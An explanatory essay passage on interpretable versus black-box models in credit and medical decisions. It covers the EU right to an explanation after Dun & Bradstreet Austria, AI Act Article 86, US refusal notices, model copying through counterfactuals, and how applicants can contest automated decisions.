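Doctors often rely on treatments they can't explain. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. That trust comes from clinical trials and the institutions that approve drugs. Plausible theories, by contrast, have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing more tissue would stop the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, a hospital should judge a model by how well it has performed in tests, and a patient who refuses a more accurate model because nobody can interpret it takes an unnecessary risk.

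Accuracy tests can miss errors that matter when a model is used. The pneumonia models that gave asthmatic patients a low risk were accurate on hospital records, but would have failed if a hospital had used them to decide whom to send home. A trial in a hospital could have revealed this, but only through harm to patients, whereas the researchers found the problem by reading a rule. Similarly, banks never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, so their accuracy figures cover only the applicants they approved.

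Babic and colleagues don't think accuracy is enough either. They want a model to be both reliable and justifiable, meaning that there are good moral reasons for how its use distributes benefits and harms. If a model allocates donated organs, for instance, people should ask whether the resulting pattern is fair, and an account of the calculation won't settle that. To show that understanding doesn't guarantee trust, Babic and colleagues imagine a fully transparent organ queue that is fair except that it penalises patients who drive red sports cars. Anyone who understood it would trust it less. The example arguably favours Rudin, because people can object to the penalty only if they know about it.

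They also call interpretable models "laudable where they can be developed". Their doubts concern images, text and other complex data, so they might well agree with Rudin about a loan decided on income and debt. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

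Other philosophers defend approximate explanations. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* draws on the philosophy of science to answer the charge that post-hoc methods merely rationalise. Physicists learn a lot from models without friction, though no real surface is frictionless. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* similarly argues that imperfect explanations can connect a model's calculations to the natural phenomenon scientists are studying.

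These defences suit researchers, who can test an idea from an explanation against nature. An applicant can't run experiments on the bank, and *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* excludes proprietary systems. Counterfactuals need this kind of defence less than LIME does because they can be exact.

### The cost of a readable model

Interpretable models take more work to build. Their restrictions make optimisation harder, someone has to decide what experts in the field would find readable, and many organisations lack analysts with the right training. In 2019 Rudin called the computational hurdle formidable but thought that, for high-stakes decisions, avoiding a flawed model was worth the extra work.

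Good simple models are now easier to find. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026) reports on a keynote in which Rudin blamed the poor reputation of simple models on old algorithms that optimised them badly, a barrier that modern computing has largely removed. Her group's software can list all the decision trees that are nearly as good as the best one and let users filter them, for example by fairness. A bank using it would shift time from computing models to choosing among them.

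Rudin's main medical example in the keynote began with a black box, a widely used model that predicted breast cancer years in advance from mammograms. Her team found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breast. They built a much simpler model around that asymmetry, and it performed nearly as well. Studying the black box was therefore a step towards replacing it, a use she had already allowed in 2019. But her proposed ban applies only when performance is the same, so it might not cover this case.

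In AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin accepts black boxes for advertising and other uses where mistakes matter little, and for uses where a person can check and correct the output, such as outlining organs on a medical scan. Loan refusals don't fit the second exception, because a loan officer can't tell that a refusal is wrong by looking at it.

She also says in that interview that nobody knows how to make large language models interpretable, or even what "interpretable" would mean for them. A bank that wants to use a language model to judge applications therefore can't follow her usual advice and build an interpretable version. It can either explain the black box as well as possible or do without it. Rudin clearly prefers the second option. In HealthExec's interview *Prominent tech scholar*, she saw no reason to trust ChatGPT with high-stakes medical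 decisions when it confidently gives wrong answers.

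## What explanation does the law require, and can the model stay secret?

A bank that keeps its black-box model may still be legally required to explain a refusal to the applicant. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The regulation mentions an explanation only in Recital 71, and recitals are introductory remarks that guide courts but are not binding. The binding articles require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Wachter and colleagues interpreted this as a general description of the system, similar to a privacy notice, that a company could write before making any decisions.

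They also doubted that a stricter duty could work. Some networks already had more than ten million parameters, while people can hold about seven items in working memory, so a duty to explain a model's logic to laypeople might rule out many standard methods. They proposed that companies instead give counterfactuals for both favourable decisions and refusals, even when a person had some part in the decision. This went beyond what they thought the GDPR required, but they expected it to serve the regulation's aims without revealing trade secrets.

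### The €10 phone contract

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on EU law, read the GDPR differently in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The bureau told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score it disclosed indicated very good credit standing, which didn't fit the refusal. In 2019 an Austrian court found that the bureau had explained too little. The bureau added nothing, and the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided the bureau had done enough.

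CK then went to court herself to have the ruling enforced. The court's expert wanted the bureau to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check this information, the bureau would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all of this disclosure.

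The Court held that people have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result (paragraph 57). It reasoned that the GDPR lets people state their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, and that they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. The company must therefore explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, however complicated the model is. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59).

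Under paragraph 62, the Austrian court could find it sufficient, for a credit profile like CK's, to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is very close to a counterfactual, though the Court doesn't use the word. The remedy Wachter and colleagues proposed therefore remains viable, although their reading of the law no longer holds.

### Is one counterfactual enough?

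The Court left the Austrian judges to decide what would be sufficient for CK, and it didn't specify how many variations a company has to describe. Suppose the bank's letter tells the refused applicant only that a debt of £5,000 would have got her the loan. Under paragraph 61, she must be able to understand which of her personal data the bank used. The letter doesn't mention income, so she can't tell that the bank used it. A letter giving both options, £6,000 more income or £3,000 less debt, would be safer. For a larger model, the bank could also list the features the model uses.

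The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), goes slightly further than paragraph 61. Under its wording, the person must understand both which of her data the company used and how it used them. Press releases aren't binding, but a judge who applied that wording strictly might reject a bare counterfactual, because it gives the model's output for different data but doesn't explain how the model reached the actual output.

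The words "actually applied" are a bigger problem for LIME, because the bank never used LIME's linear model to make decisions. The Court didn't discuss LIME, so this is only a likely reading.

Publishing an interpretable model doesn't automatically satisfy the Court either. The bank can state its loan formula in one plain sentence, which describes the procedure actually applied better than any counterfactual does. But if a hospital published all 4,000 terms of the additive model for readmissions, that probably wouldn't count as an explanation in the Court's sense. The hospital would still need to give each patient a short summary, as it would with a black box. Unlike Rudin's proposed ban, the judgment doesn't require anyone to replace a black box.

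The right also covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023 the Court interpreted "decision" broadly in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026, *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*). CK's case shows that a bureau may have to give the explanation even if another company sends the refusal. But if a loan officer really weighs each application, the bank may not have this duty.

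### Who decides what is a trade secret?

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy entitled it to withhold anything further. Austrian law supported this, since it generally denied people access to their data where access would endanger a business secret. The Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't permit such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers the information secret must hand it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person gets to see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the scores the expert wanted CK to have for comparison.

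The bank can therefore still keep its formula from the public, but it can't decide alone whether secrecy is justified. An applicant will often find it hard to argue that she needs the formula, because the Court doesn't regard a complex formula as an explanation. Showing the formula to a judge may be more useful, because the judge can then check whether the bank's letter is true.

Disputes about credit scores continue in national courts, and PPC Land, a trade publication, describes several in *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*. A court in Wiesbaden ordered SCHUFA to explain which factors lay behind one person's score of 85.96%. In June 2026, however, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court rejected one argument for access to a bureau's inputs. A man had asked for the general economic statistics that a credit bureau used to calculate his score, arguing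 that they were his personal data because the bureau had linked them to his age and place of residence. A lower court agreed, but the higher court held that although his score is personal data, general statistics don't become personal data just because a bureau uses them to calculate it.

That court expressly left open whether the bureau must disclose the statistics as part of the logic of the decision, under the provision the Court of Justice had interpreted in CK's case. So an applicant who wants to know what went into her score, apart from her own data, has to rely on the right to an explanation. How far that right extends to a model's parameters is unsettled.

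### Article 86 of the AI Act

The *EU AI Act* also covers decisions in which a person took part. Its Article 86 applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, a trade association, notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 would therefore still apply to a bank if a loan officer looked at the score before refusing the applicant.

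A counterfactual fits this wording less well than it fits paragraph 62, because "With a debt of £5,000, you would have got the loan" doesn't describe what the officer did with the score. The bank would have to add, for example, that the officer could have overruled the negative score but saw no reason to. Günther and colleagues suggest that their explanation cards could help providers meet the Act's requirements.

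It is less clear when people can start using this right. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones the rules for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. For the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, those sections apply from 2 December 2027. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it seems to have applied since August 2026.

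The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed by the amended Article 113. A bank could argue that no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so nobody can invoke Article 86 against it until then. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and so doesn't depend on the postponed rules. Both arguments seem reasonable, and a court may have to choose between them.

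The Omnibus amends the AI Act and two other regulations but not the GDPR, so it does not change the GDPR's rules on automated decisions in Article 22. The European Commission has separately proposed changes to the GDPR, including a narrower definition of personal data. PPC Land reports that the European data protection authorities warned against that change.

### American refusal notices

American law has required lenders to give reasons for much longer, but it requires a different kind of explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, an applicant who is refused credit can get a statement of the specific principal reasons. The lender doesn't have to state what would have changed the decision, and it can keep its formula secret. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant,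 so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying more.

For lenders that use scoring systems, the commentary describes acceptable ways to find the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for people whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. The choice can change which reason comes first. Compared with the average applicant, the refused applicant loses 0.5 on income and 0.2 on debt, so her notice would list income first. Suppose that people who barely pass earn £32,000 and owe £6,000 on average. Compared with them, she loses 0.1 on income and 0.2 on debt, so her notice would list debt first.

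Such a notice is more like an attribution than a counterfactual, and she can't learn from either one how much would have to change. Its advantage is that it should also list things she can't change, which a program built for recourse leaves out.

### Copying a model from its counterfactuals

Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals partly because a company can give them without giving its model away. This holds for a single counterfactual, but someone who collects many can use them to copy the model. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, used counterfactuals from black-box models trained on real datasets to build copies that were accurate and agreed closely with the originals, even with few queries. *DualCF* (2022) reports a method that produces faithful copies with far fewer queries than earlier attacks.

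Counterfactuals make a model easier to copy because they usually lie close to its decision boundary. Suppose a rival lender wants to know what income the bank requires of someone who owes £8,000, and knows only that it is between £30,000 and £60,000. If the bank just approves or refuses, each query can halve the range, so the rival needs five queries to get within £1,000. One counterfactual that changes only income gives the figure immediately. Two such answers reveal the boundary of the whole loan formula, and for a linear model with 20 features, 20 suitable points on the boundary are enough. The most readable models are therefore among the easiest to copy, and a bank that sends out counterfactuals may not be able to keep a simple formula secret for long.

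This is consistent with the proof by Günther and colleagues that even many valid counterfactuals can be uninformative about a complex model, because that proof concerns what can be inferred with certainty. A copier only needs to match the bank's decisions on most applicants, and the models in these experiments were evidently regular enough for that.

*DualCF* suggests several defences, some of which would make the explanations worse. The company can watch for suspicious patterns of queries, which does not harm honest users. It can add superfluous features to the model and its explanations to mislead attackers, but these would also mislead applicants. It can also offer counterfactuals for only one outcome, for example for refusals but not approvals, though Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations for both. A bank that sends one letter to each real applicant runs little risk. The risk is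 greater on a website where anyone can enter invented figures and get an instant explanation.

Counterfactuals can also reveal other people's private information. FACE, the method that searches for a path through past customers, returns a real person's record from the training data, so the applicant's letter would contain somebody else's income and debt. Methods that construct artificial points avoid this, but Huang and Grote (2026) warn in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that attackers may still be able to infer sensitive information from the counterfactuals. Researchers have developed methods that protect privacy, but these work only if the company limits the number of queries, which makes it harder for a person to find evidence against a decision.

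### Using an explanation to contest a decision

Someone who asks for recourse accepts the bank's refusal and wants to do better next time, while someone who contests it claims that the bank was wrong. In a contest, the applicant's interests and the bank's are opposed, and the bank usually chooses the explanation. According to Günther and colleagues, a 2022 paper by Sebastian Bordt and others, *Post-hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found that post-hoc explanations don't serve their purpose in many legal settings. They also cite its observation that the results depend heavily on the explanation program's settings, so the bank can pick a convenient answer.

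Counterfactuals are most useful for showing discrimination. Huang and Grote consider it sufficient reason to demand a review if a model would have accepted someone of another race whose data were otherwise identical. This counterfactual needn't be the nearest one. In their example, one more year of experience is the smallest change that would have got Kenji a job, but he would also have got it if he were white. A program built for recourse wouldn't report the second fact, but they argue that he may rely on it.

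Checking one characteristic at a time isn't enough either. A model might refuse a woman who isn't white, and still refuse her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same qualifications. If the law forbids a company to use ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check for each person.

Sometimes even the right counterfactual isn't enough to contest a decision. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, was the subject of a discrimination case over personality tests that employers used to screen applicants for low-skill service jobs. To contest a rejection, he would need to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also have to show that his illness had lowered the result but didn't affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point, but another applicant with the same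 counterfactual might have none.

Freiesleben and colleagues also consider decisions that are mistaken but not discriminatory. Suppose the bank refuses an applicant who owes £8,000 but would have approved her if she owed £7,990. She might object that £10 can't make the difference between a good borrower and a bad one. If she is right, the bank has misjudged one of the two cases, but its mistake may be that it would approve her at £7,990. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a counterfactual, combined with a correct intuition like hers, shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere nearby. LIME supports an even weaker conclusion, because a slope in the wrong direction may show only that an estimated probability is wrong, even though every nearby decision is correct. Most models make some mistakes on cases close to most people's, so neither result gives the bank much reason to reverse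 its decision.

They propose three kinds of evidence that would:

- **Wrong data.** The applicant proves that the bank recorded her income incorrectly, and the model approves her with the right figure. She needs to see her data and try the corrected values.
- **Facts the model ignores.** She has savings that the formula leaves out, and they make her a much safer borrower than her score suggests.
- **Disagreement between equally good models.** The bank could have trained other models in the same way, with equally good results, and many of them would have approved her.

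If 40 of 100 such models approve a person and 60 refuse her, a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her, whichever answer is correct. This is the error rate of picking a model at random, not the probability that this particular refusal was wrong. The disagreement does show that her refusal depended partly on luck. For example, the rival loan formula with weights of 0.04 and −0.12 approves someone who earns £22,000 and owes £2,000, while the bank's formula refuses them. But both formulas refuse the applicant with an income of £30,000 and a debt of £8,000, so she cannot use the rival formula to challenge her refusal.

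Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already entitles people to all of this evidence. Their case is strongest for the first two kinds, because the Court of Justice confirmed that people may check their own data, and Article 22 lets them state their point of view. Their case for the third relies on a broad reading of the right to an explanation and on Recital 71, under which companies should minimise errors. Testing for disagreement would also require the bank to train many models that all meet its fairness standards.

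The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they ask for different amounts of proof. Freiesleben and colleagues want evidence that would justify reversing a decision, while Huang and Grote want enough to show a serious possibility of error, so that someone reviews the case. The £10 difference might justify reviewing the file even though it can't show that the applicant deserved the loan.

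An explanation is also of little use to an applicant who can't check it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes an applicant who is told that she has "insufficient credit history" but can't verify this or compare her treatment with that of similar people. Huang and Grote suggest letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the subject. In their example, a model rates Yaojun, a vegan, as likely to develop chronic fatigue because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. To contest the prediction, he or someone helping him would need to know enough medicine to ask about his diet. Case workers cost money, and each extra question gives anyone trying to copy the model another answer to work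 from. If a bank published its formula, it wouldn't have to limit questions, because applicants could work out the answers themselves.
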